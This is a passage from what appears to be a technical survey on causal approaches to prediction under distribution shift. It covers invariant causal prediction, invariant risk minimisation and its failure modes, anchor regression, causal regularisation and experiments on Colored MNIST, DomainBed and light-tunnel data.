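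The table gives the mean squared error of predicting Y as a multiple of C. In the middle columns, everybody's exposure rises by the stated amount, which leaves the link between C and H in place. In the last column, somebody sets C directly, which removes that link.

| Slope | Training | C rises by 1 | C rises by 3 | C set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (regression) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 27 |
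| 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.56 | 13.1 |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) analyse such cases in general in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They model the outcome as f(X) plus a noise term, where f is called the causal function and hidden variables may affect both X and the noise. The goal is to find the predictor with the lowest worst-case squared error over a stated set of interventions.

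If at least one intervention in the set cuts the link between X and the hidden variables, the causal function f has the lowest possible worst-case error. Its error equals the variance of the noise term under every intervention in the set. Under the intervention that cuts the link, the error of any other function g is that same variance plus the average of (f(X) − g(X))², so its worst-case error can't be lower. For linear predictors, f is the only solution if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

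If the interventions are limited and preserve the link, another function can have a lower worst-case error than the causal function. When exposure rises by at most 1, the best slope in the table is 1.33, with a worst-case error of 1.67, compared with 2 for the causal function. Anchor regression, a method for learning from several environments, uses such limits. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor chosen for one set of interventions is never worse than the causal function within that set, but can be worse outside it. For example, the slope of 1.33 has an error of 2.56 if exposure rises by 3.

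All of this assumes that we know the causal function, which we cannot learn here from data on C and Y alone. It can help to have an instrument, which is an observed variable that affects the outcome only through the inputs and is independent of the hidden variables. Suppose patients enter wards at random, and the ward, Z, affects exposure, so that C := Z + H + N₁. Raising Z by 1 raises both C and Y by 1 on average, and the increase in Y divided by the increase in C gives the causal slope. H does not affect this ratio because it is independent of Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that even when there are too few instruments to determine the causal function, they can yield a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, provided the future changes are strong shifts in the instruments.

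Knowing the causal slope isn't always enough to identify the best predictor. Christiansen and colleagues consider interventions that make the input C a fixed multiple of the hidden variable H, such as C := 5H. Because H is unmeasured, its scale is unknown. Doubling H and halving its effects per unit leaves the training data unchanged, but after the intervention, C is twice as large relative to H's effect on Y.

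Their impossibility proposition is that, for any slope other than the causal one and any number c, some model with the same training distribution makes that slope's worst-case error at least c higher than the lowest achievable one. In the example with frailty, the causal slope keeps its error of 2 in all these models, but somebody who knew the scale could reach an error of 1, because C now reveals H exactly. So no single predictor is close to the best in every model that fits the data.

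### New ranges and selected patients

Even if the distribution of Y given its causes is the same everywhere, it may be unknown for inputs absent from the training data. If exposure ranged from 0 to 10 in training, many functions fit the data perfectly but give different values at 20. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function can be any continuous function, every predictor can be arbitrarily far from optimal on inputs outside the observed range, even if the causal function is known exactly within that range. A similar problem arises when a new hospital may have input values that occurred in none of the training hospitals.

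Assumptions about the shape of the function restore some of the guarantee. If the function is linear, its values on the observed range determine it everywhere. If its slope never exceeds K, two candidates that agree on the observed range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. For interventions that cut the link with hidden variables, the excess worst-case error is therefore at most 4K²δ². This bound does not depend on how far the new distribution is from the old one by other measures. With K = 0.5, the bound is 4 at a distance of 2 and 16 at a distance of 4, where it may be too large to be useful.

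The invariance proof also assumes that the training data represent the people the model will make predictions for. Hospital records usually cover a selected group. Suppose that in the original example with C, Y and E, patients go to hospital only if their severity is above zero. In the whole population, people with C = −2 have an average severity of −2. Among those in the records, the average is 0.37, because only unusually severe cases appear. A flexible model trained on the records would predict 0.37 for everyone with C = −2, even though it uses only the direct cause of Y and Y's mechanism has not changed.

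If the model serves only patients who come to hospital by the same rule, its predictions remain correct. Selection based on C alone is also harmless, because it doesn't affect the distribution of Y given C. Selection based on the marker E, however, can make the predictions wrong. If doctors admit patients with a high marker and the laboratory then changes how it measures the marker, different patients are admitted, and the distribution of Y given C among them changes. In the graph, admission is an effect of the outcome, and looking only at admitted patients amounts to including admission among the inputs. A selection diagram that includes admission would show the problem, but one drawn only for the recorded variables would not.

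### Bounding the risk when the graph leaves it open

The source data and the graph are often compatible with many target distributions. *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019) proposes choosing an action that performs well against all of them. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a general method for calculating a given classifier's worst-case performance across them.

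The calculation is easiest to follow with one binary input X, a binary outcome Y and an unknown confounder. Whatever the hidden variables are, in any one case they can make Y respond to X in only four ways: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X or the opposite of X. A complete model is therefore a set of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a type of response. The source data fix some sums of these probabilities, and every mechanism that a source shares with the target adds constraints. Among the target models that satisfy all the constraints, the method searches for the one that gives the highest prediction error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tight, so no smaller bound would be valid given the same data and assumptions.

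In one of their examples, the target shares the mechanism of Y with one source and the mechanism of X with another. The classifier that predicts the opposite of X errs in about 11% of cases in the first source and about 6% in the second. Its error in the target could be at most 18%, the lowest worst-case error they found for any classifier.

Another example shows that the separation test can be too strict. The outcome depends on ten binary causes and a hidden switch, which reverses the outcome in 20% of cases. A variable W records the switch almost perfectly in the sources but no better than chance in the target. A variable Z equals the outcome in 90% of cases and copies W in the rest.

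| Inputs used | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Z fails the separation test because W affects it and W's mechanism shifts. But the shift can increase the prediction error only slightly, since Z copies W in only a tenth of cases. A bound on the error is therefore more informative here than a test of whether the distribution stays exactly the same.

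For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks. Their training procedure finds the worst permitted environment for the current classifier, simulates data from it, retrains the classifier on all the environments simulated so far, and repeats. With unlimited data, it returns a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case risk. In the example above, it returned the classifier that predicts Y by Z, with an estimated worst-case error of 5%. But the stated assumptions seem to allow W to disagree with the outcome in every case, which could raise the error to 10%, so the numerical search may have missed the worst environment.

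They also tested the method on Colored MNIST, allowing the link between colour and label to change. Ordinary training produced a classifier with an estimated worst-case error of about 95%. The new procedure reached about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because only their procedure received the selection diagram. The procedure also depends on the diagram being correct. If the diagram omits an arrow from the shift node to a variable whose mechanism changes, the search excludes the environments where that mechanism changes, and the calculated bound can be too low.

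## Methods that learn stable relations from several environments

People who build predictors rarely know the causal graph behind their data, but they can partly make up for this by comparing environments. If a relation between inputs and outcome is the same in five hospitals that differ in many other ways, it is more likely to hold in a sixth than a relation that varies among the five. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual practice of pooling and shuffling data before training discards the information about which relations vary. In the paper's example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% of those in another stand on green pasture. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but it can't be seen once the photographs are mixed.

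The choice of environments matters. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which relations are stable. Grouping the data by an effect of the outcome can make a stable relation look unstable. In the example with exposure C, severity Y and blood marker E, suppose we group patients by whether E is high. Among patients with equal exposure, those in the high-marker group will be more severely ill, although the disease works the same way in both groups. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen showed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) that grouping by a variable the outcome does not influence avoids this problem if there are no hidden confounders.

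### Invariant causal prediction

The direct causes of an outcome form an invariant feature set as long as nothing changes the outcome's own mechanism. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, uses this fact to search for the causes. In its linear version it has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether a regression of the outcome on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all environments.
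2. Keep the subsets that pass, meaning that the test does not reject them at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every reported input is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets contains only direct causes. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. It also doesn't require knowing which variables differ between the environments.

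With C and E as the candidate predictors of Y, there are four subsets to test. The table assumes two environments and enough data for the test to detect any difference.

| Inputs tested | Only E's mechanism differs | Only C's distribution differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | passes | fails | fails |
| C | passes | passes | passes |
| E | fails | fails | fails |
| C and E | fails | passes | fails |
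| **Reported** | **nothing** | **C** | **C** |

If the environments differ only in how the laboratory measures E, severity has the same distribution in both. The empty set then passes, so the intersection is empty. This result contains no false cause, but a predictor limited to the reported inputs would give every patient the same value and have a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses C.

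When only exposure differs between environments, {C} and {C, E} both pass. A predictor that uses {C, E} would have an error of 0.5 at first, but the error would rise to 3.5 if the coefficient a in E := aY + N₃ later changed from 1 to −1. The method reports only C, which protects against this change even though a was the same in every training environment.

Small samples also lead to empty results, because the test then rejects too few subsets. The result can also be empty when effects cancel. Peters and colleagues give a case in which Y is the sum of X₂, X₃ and noise, and X₃ is −X₂ plus noise. One environment is undisturbed, a second sets X₂ to 0, and a third sets X₃ to 0. If the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution, then X₂ + X₃ has that distribution in all three environments. The empty set therefore passes the test, although both inputs are causes and each has been intervened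 on. This happens only because both interventions set the variable to its usual average. For linear models with normal noise, separate interventions that set each input to a value other than its average are enough to identify all the causes. A single second environment that randomly rescales the noise of every input is also enough.

The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 40 inputs have about 1.1 trillion subsets. One remedy is to preselect promising inputs with an ordinary regression method. If the preselection misses a true cause with probability at most α, the permitted chance of a false cause rises from α to 2α.

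In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, with 1,000 datasets for each, invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false selections at or below about 5%, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best method for finding the complete set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed for noise that is not normally distributed.

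### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for photographs, because no individual pixel causes the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for a representation Φ, a function that computes features from the raw input. They require that the same final predictor w, applied to those features, be optimal in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average outcome for a given value of Φ is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) selects the representation with the lowest training risk among those that meet this condition.

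The condition allows the amount of noise to vary. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the residual variance doubles. The condition accepts X₁ because the best slope on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. A regression on both inputs fails the condition, since its weight on X₁ is 0.09 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second.

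Checking the condition directly is expensive, because each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e. To understand the penalty, imagine multiplying all predictions by a number w. If they already have the best scale for environment e, a tiny change in w away from 1 neither raises nor lowers the risk, so the derivative is zero. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a large λ rules out predictors that would need rescaling in some environment.

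If a = 1 in one environment and a = ½ in the other, the all-features predictor (C + E)/2 has a derivative of 0 in the first and −0.25 in the second, where its predictions are too small. It is therefore penalized, while C is not. But the best multiple of E is 2E/3 in both environments, so this predictor has no penalty either. Its average error across the two is 1, the same as C's, so IRMv1 does not favor either. If a becomes −1, the error of 2E/3 rises to 6. Training on a third environment with another value of a would have given 2E/3 a penalty.

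Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments extends to all environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions that Φ retains. This formula gives 3 environments for two inputs and one retained dimension, and 100 for a hundred inputs and ten retained dimensions. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, including one on Colored MNIST, but they could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models.

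### Too few environments, and a condition that is too weak

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification problem in which some hidden features have a stable relation to the label and others, called spurious, have a relation that varies between environments. If the raw input is a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM generally finds the stable ones when there are more environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, or an equal number, IRM selects a predictor that relies on spurious features, because some such predictor satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training risk than the best stable predictor.

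Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and all features have independent noise with variance 1. A stable feature averages Y, so predicting Y from its sign is right in 84% of cases. Two spurious features average 2Y and Y in one environment, and Y and 2Y in the other. Their sum averages 3Y in both environments, so the best way to predict Y from the sum is the same in both. A predictor that combines the sum with the stable feature satisfies IRM's condition and is right in 99% of training cases. In a new environment where the spurious features average −2Y and −Y, it is right in only 7%. A predictor that uses only the sum also satisfies the condition and is right in 98% of training cases. IRM's condition and a low training risk therefore do not ensure that a predictor uses the stable feature. This problem can arise in practice because photographs may contain thousands of spurious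 features, while datasets seldom have more than a handful of environments.

The problem is worse for nonlinear models, because a flexible network can behave differently in different regions of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features, it can match the best stable predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, so its penalty is tiny. But in an environment far from the training ones, it makes almost the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model. If the spurious relations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong nearly every time. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training a real network would find it.

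In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) identify a flaw in IRMv1 that adding more environments may not fix. They reduce each Colored MNIST image to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit bit agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The colour bit agrees in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor, with λ in IRMv1 taken to infinity.

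| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full version of IRM uses only the digit and is equally accurate in every environment, whereas IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ordinary training does. They differ because full IRM compares the average outcome for each value of Φ, while the IRMv1 penalty uses only one overall average per environment. The IRMv1 predictor is slightly overconfident when the two bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training environments, so the penalty is zero. They also cancel in every other environment of this family, and adding environments does not change which predictor IRMv1 selects as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in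 each added environment.

Full IRM would need only two of these environments, but it assumes we know the exact probabilities, which we never do. In a finite sample, average outcomes differ slightly between environments even for stable features, so probably no useful predictor meets the condition exactly. Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in a solvable three-environment problem by at most half a percentage point. After this change, the only solution with an infinite λ was to predict 0 for everything. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there was no principled way to choose it.

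Several groups have proposed other penalties. Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the variance of the risks across environments to the average risk. This excludes 2E/3 in the example above, since its errors are 0.67 and 1.33, while C has an error of 1 in both environments. But C + 2E/3 also has an error of 1 in both, so the method can't distinguish it from C, even though its error is 3.67 when a = −1. Equal risk can also be the wrong goal. In the example where the outcome's noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the causal predictor's risk doubles, so it incurs a penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to risk extrapolation and several similar methods.

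In 2021 Kartik Ahuja and colleagues combined the invariance condition with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input the representation keeps. This favours dropping a spurious feature that doesn't improve prediction once the stable features are known. The marker E improves prediction even when C is known, so the invariance condition would still have to exclude it.

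According to Kostin and colleagues, ordinary training on pooled data often outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict poorly in the environment of interest.

### Anchor regression

Perfect invariance protects against shifts of any size, which may be more protection than anyone needs. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, aims at shifts of limited strength. It uses an anchor A, an observed variable that shifts the other variables but is not affected by them, such as the hospital a patient happens to attend. The coefficients b minimise

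‖y − Xb‖² + (γ − 1) ‖P_A(y − Xb)‖².

The first term is the usual sum of squared residuals. In the second term, P_A replaces each residual with its best linear prediction from the anchor. If the anchor is a hospital label, this prediction is the average residual for that hospital, so the second term is large when the model's predictions are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another. At γ = 1 the second term is zero, leaving ordinary least squares. As γ approaches infinity, the residuals must become uncorrelated with the anchor, the condition that defines instrumental-variable regression.

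The earlier example with unrecorded frailty H shows what lies between these extremes. Patients now come in equal numbers from two wards, and

C := A + H + N₁, Y := C + H + N₂,

where A is 1 in one ward and −1 in the other. The causal slope is 1. Anchor regression gives C a slope of 1 + 1/(γ + 2), which falls from 1.33 at γ = 1 towards 1. The table gives the mean squared error when the wards shift exposure by 1, as in training, or by more.

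| γ | Slope on C | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.56 | 12.7 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 2.66 |
| ∞ (instrumental variables) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No other slope has a worst-case error below 1.09 for shifts of up to 3, which is √9 times the shift in training. More generally, in a linear model, the anchor-regression predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor caused in training and up to √γ times as strong. To choose γ, the user has to decide how large a shift to prepare for. Choosing γ = 9 makes predictions about 10% less accurate if the wards don't change.

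Anchor regression does not protect the predictor against shifts in directions other than those the anchor produces. An anchor with two values also provides very little information when there are many inputs. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, simulate a model in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with one environment shifting X₁ and the other shifting X₂. The environment label gives only one condition, that the average residuals be equal in both environments, which is not enough to determine two coefficients. Even with infinite γ, anchor regression did not reach the causal coefficients of 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

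### Learning from changes in variance

When the anchor is an environment label, anchor regression responds only to changes in averages. Suppose that A averages zero in both wards, but is always 0 in one and has a variance of 4 in the other. The average residual is then zero in both wards for every slope b, and the anchor penalty has no effect. Yet the mean squared error in the second ward exceeds that in the first by

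4(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at the causal slope of 1. Frailty contributes equally to the error in both wards and so drops out of the difference.

Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), a method by Xinwei Shen, Peter Bühlmann and Armeen Taeb, extends anchor regression to interventions that add random noise, so environments may differ in variance as well as in average. Berarducci and colleagues describe its guarantee as covering a set of unseen disturbances that depends on the training data. DRIG assumes a linear structural causal model and needs a reference environment without interventions.

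Their own method, a new version of causal regularisation, does without both assumptions. It uses two environments and chooses linear coefficients b to minimise

average risk + (γ/2) (b − b*)ᵀ G (b − b*).

Here b* is the value of b at which a small change in b affects both environments' risks equally. The matrix G measures how much the variation of the inputs differs between environments. The inputs may vary more in the first environment in some directions and more in the second in others, so the method counts every difference as positive. In the example with the wards, b* is 1 and the penalty is (γ/2) × 4(1 − b)². With γ = 0 the method is least squares with equal weight on each environment, and as γ grows the coefficients approach b*.

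The objective equals the worst-case risk over all distributions in which the mean square of every linear combination of inputs and outcome stays within a limit. For each combination, the limit is the average of its mean squares in the two training environments plus γ/2 times a term for their differences. This result requires only finite variances, and it holds even if the two environments have different causal graphs. However, the predictor may have no causal meaning. In one simulated example, an intervention also shifted the outcome itself, and the coefficients approached 0.44 and −0.92 instead of the causal values of 1 and 0.

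For b* to be causal, the average outcome given its direct causes must be linear in those causes and the same in both environments. The causal residual, what remains of Y after subtracting the effect of its causes, must also have the same average product with each input in both environments. Finally, the environments must differ in every direction of the input space. Additive shifts in the inputs satisfy the condition on the residual, even with hidden confounders, but other interventions may not. In the example with C, Y and E, the average product of E and the residual N₂ is a, so the condition fails when a differs between environments. If a is 1 in one environment and ½ in the other, b* has a coefficient of 2 for C and 0 for E. The resulting predictor, 2C, is stable because its error doesn't depend on a, but that error is 2, which is no better than guessing zero for everyone.

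Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on human retinal cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. They trained it on 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes, then evaluated it in 417 environments with other interventions. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of these environments, usually by a small margin, while causal regularisation was clearly better in a few. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, causal regularisation had the lower error in 77%. Cross-validation then chose a weight of only 0.28, and the comparison included no ordinary penalty such as ridge regression, so part of the gain may come from the way many penalties stabilise estimates in small samples.

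Another test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device that contains lamps, polarisers and sensors and has a known causal graph. The task was to find the 5 direct causes of an infrared reading among 17 variables. Cross-validation set the penalty to zero for 521 of the 1,378 pairs of environments. In the other 857, the penalised method correctly left out 68% of non-causes, compared with 64% for least squares, and both found about 64% of the causes. The infrared reading has no effects among the other variables, so least squares could pick up fewer spurious correlations than in many applications.

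### Images and text

Invariant causal prediction, anchor regression and anchor regression's successors work best when each input could plausibly be a cause or an effect. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation in images operates between the objects shown, not between pixels. Likewise, a letter or word fragment in a text seldom corresponds to one causal variable. Causal representation learning, the research programme that Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, assumes that hidden variables Z, such as an animal's shape, the background and the lighting, follow a structural causal model, and that an unknown function g turns them into the observed image X = g(Z). It aims to recover Z and its causal graph from X, but not the names or units of the variables.

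Invariance alone cannot achieve this. Suppose that

Y := Z₁ + Z₂ + noise,

and that every environment leaves this mechanism unchanged. The distribution of Y given Z₁ and Z₂ is then the same everywhere. But somebody could describe each image by W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₁ − Z₂ instead. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so the distribution of Y given W₁ and W₂ is also the same everywhere. No test of invariance can show which pair contains the real causal variables, however many environments there are.

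This ambiguity is harmless for predicting Y, because both descriptions lead to the same predictions, but it matters for predicting the effects of an intervention. Changing Z₁ alone alters both W₁ and W₂, so a researcher who mistook W₁ and W₂ for separate mechanisms would expect to be able to change one without the other.

Invariance doesn't establish the direction of causation either. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the label produces the stable features, but they note that the same distribution could equally well arise from the features producing the label. Some invariant laws have no obvious causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature under a wide range of conditions without specifying which is the cause.

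Identifying the hidden variables therefore requires further assumptions, about g or about how environments differ. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and each new environment changes the distribution of only one of them, the distributions of W₁ and W₂ both change every time. This is a reason to prefer Z₁ and Z₂ if one accepts the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. But photographs and text from the internet seldom come with a record of what changed between two sources, and pictures from two websites may differ in animals, cameras and backgrounds all at once.

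## Experiments in which researchers make the interventions

Hospitals differ in many ways, so comparing them seldom shows which difference made a model fail. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one mechanism themselves and keeping the others fixed. They then check whether errors rise where theory predicts.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the 2019 paper in which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each image 0 if the digit was below five and 1 otherwise. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, paired each label with a colour, and coloured every digit red or green. The digit's colour matched its final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

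Colour is therefore an effect of the label, and only the mechanism that produces colour changes. A model that uses only colour is right in 85% of training cases and 10% of test cases. A model that identifies every digit correctly is right in 75% of both, because of the flipped labels. Without the flips, the digit would predict the label almost perfectly, and colour would add little to a model's accuracy in training.

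Jalaldoust and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same two training environments. They searched for the colouring rule that would cause each model the most errors, rather than using a fixed test environment. The table gives the accuracies from 2019 and the approximate worst-case accuracies from the re-run.

| Model | Training, 2019 | Test, 2019 | Worst case, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
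| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% | 5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% | 35% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation did much worse in the re-run, and the harsher test can't fully explain this. In 2019 it classified 66.9% of test images correctly. Colour agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images, so the model must have been right on at least 56.9 of every 90 others. If every colour had been misleading, its accuracy would therefore still have been about 63% or more, compared with 35% in the re-run. The same method, trained on nearly the same data, must have produced two models that relied on colour to very different degrees, presumably because the training settings differed.

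The re-run also included group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error in the worst training environment. Its worst-case accuracy was about 10%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even in the training environment where colour is less reliable, it is right in 80% of cases, while the digit is right in only 75%, so minimising the error there still favours using colour.

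Jalaldoust and colleagues' causal method, the only one given a causal diagram, matched the colour-blind model. Its search for bad environments first found one in which green digits almost always had label 1. A classifier trained on that environment learned to use colour, and the next search found an environment with the link reversed, where nearly all the classifier's predictions were wrong. With data from both environments, colour no longer helped predict the label, and the classifier learned to read the digits.

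### Tuned baselines on larger benchmarks

Colored MNIST also shows why it is hard to choose a method's settings. Researchers usually choose settings such as the penalty weight in invariant risk minimisation by comparing accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, this favours a weight small enough to let the model use colour, because colour raises accuracy in those environments. Choosing the weight by accuracy in the test environment avoids the problem but uses information that nobody would have in practice.

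*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets in which every method gets the same networks, data splits and tuning effort. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or outperformed many specialised methods. Most of the datasets contain photographs or drawings from different sources, and the result is a good guide to whether the methods help on such data. It is a poor test of the theory behind them, because nobody knows exactly which mechanisms differ between the sources.

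In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on tasks that included recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens, diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, and judging sentiment in a new collection of videos. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these using only data from the training environments.

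The table gives accuracies for ordinary training and eight specialised methods. The last column gives the accuracy when the model was trained on data from the test environment.

| Task | Ordinary training | Average of the eight | Best of the eight | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
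| Sentiment | 65.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. That seems too harsh for motor faults, where the best method removes more than a quarter of the errors. But it is hard to know in advance which method to use. The method that did best on kitchen actions from video and sound came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. The best of eight methods will also tend to look good partly by luck.

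Most of the eight methods try to balance or align the different kinds of input, and none uses a causal graph, so the study is only indirect evidence about causal methods. It does show how much room for improvement remains. Under one of the four motor operating conditions, ordinary training gave the right answer in 42% of cases and the best specialised method in 51%, while a model trained on that condition was almost always right.

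### A light tunnel with a known causal graph

The causal structure of Colored MNIST is known by construction because a computer adds the colours. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, to produce real data whose causal structure is nearly as certain.

The light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs at one end, followed by two rotating polarisers. The angle between the polarisers determines how much light gets through. Sensors measure infrared and visible light before, between and after the polarisers. The tunnel records 41 variables besides camera images. Experimenters can manipulate 32 of these, including the brightness of each colour, the polariser angles and the sensor settings.

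Gamella and colleagues based the causal graph on physics and experiments on individual effects, then validated it with further randomised experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes the distribution of later measurements of the second. A missing arrow is less conclusive, because some effects may be too weak to detect.

One task was to predict the infrared reading of the first sensor, which sits between the lamp and the polarisers. The researchers fitted linear regressions with different inputs to 100 observations from a reference environment. They then measured each model's average absolute error on 1,000 new observations from that environment and on 1,000 from each of several interventions.

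The model that used only the causes, the brightness of the three colours, had the most stable error across all environments. Models with non-causal inputs, such as the same sensor's visible-light reading, were more accurate in the reference environment but did worse wherever an intervention affected those inputs, directly or indirectly. Like storks and births, the visible and infrared readings are related through a common cause, in this case the lamp. Changing a setting that affects only the visible-light measurement breaks the relation between the two readings but doesn't alter how the lamp affects the infrared one.

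A model with no inputs, which always predicts the average outcome in the training data, also behaved as theory predicted. Its error stayed the same in every environment except those in which the researchers changed the lamp's brightness, a cause of the outcome.

In two other tasks, neural networks had to infer causes from effects and also did worse under intervention. One network estimated the lamp's colour settings from photographs. The other estimated the position of a hatch in the wind tunnel from how air pressure changed after a short burst from a fan. Changing only the number of readings the barometer combined into each measurement could make the second network fail.

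In 2026, Kostin and colleagues used the same light-tunnel data to test prediction methods when the training environments do not reveal the relevant shift. They trained on the reference environment, one in which the first polariser's angle changed, and one in which an infrared setting of the second sensor changed, with 10,000 observations from each. In the test environment, a visible-light setting of the first sensor changed, which had not happened in any training environment. Least squares on the pooled data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction.

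Neither training intervention should affect the infrared reading of the first sensor. In theory, the empty set of inputs therefore passes the invariance test, and invariant causal prediction reports no causes. If that happened here, its model always predicted the average, which was better than the other two models' predictions. The researchers' own procedure used a few labelled observations from the test environment to choose a much better model from the candidates.

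They found a similar problem with photographs from the tunnel. The task was to predict the lamp's brightness from features computed by CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. The training environments differed only in the camera's aperture and shutter speed. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO produced very similar models, all with large errors in the new environment.

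These experiments support the invariance result for known causes, but they don't show that an algorithm could have found the causes. Gamella and colleagues tested algorithms that learn the graph from data. Two recovered the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp but did poorly on the polarisers, whose effects are nonlinear. A third did about as well as random guessing on time series from the wind tunnel, the kind of data it was designed for.

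Simulated data can hide such weaknesses. Malus' law describes how much light passes through two polarisers at a given angle. Gamella and colleagues gave measurements from the tunnel to an algorithm that searches for formulas, and the formula it returned depended on its random starting point. The algorithm found the correct formula every time on data simulated from the same law with normally distributed noise.

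The tunnels are also much simpler than a hospital or a cell, because researchers can only establish a reliable causal graph for a small system that they understand well. The interventions are cleaner than most real changes, since a computer can alter one setting and hold the others fixed. Gamella and colleagues therefore describe the chambers as a sanity check. A method that fails there may well have trouble elsewhere, but one that succeeds may still fail on larger and more complex systems.

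### Gene knockdowns

In gene experiments, researchers intervene on a system that nobody fully understands. In a dataset that Replogle and colleagues published in 2022, experimenters suppressed one gene at a time in human retinal cells and measured the activity of many genes in each cell. Suppressing a gene in this way is called a knockdown. Berarducci and colleagues used the same data to test causal regularisation.

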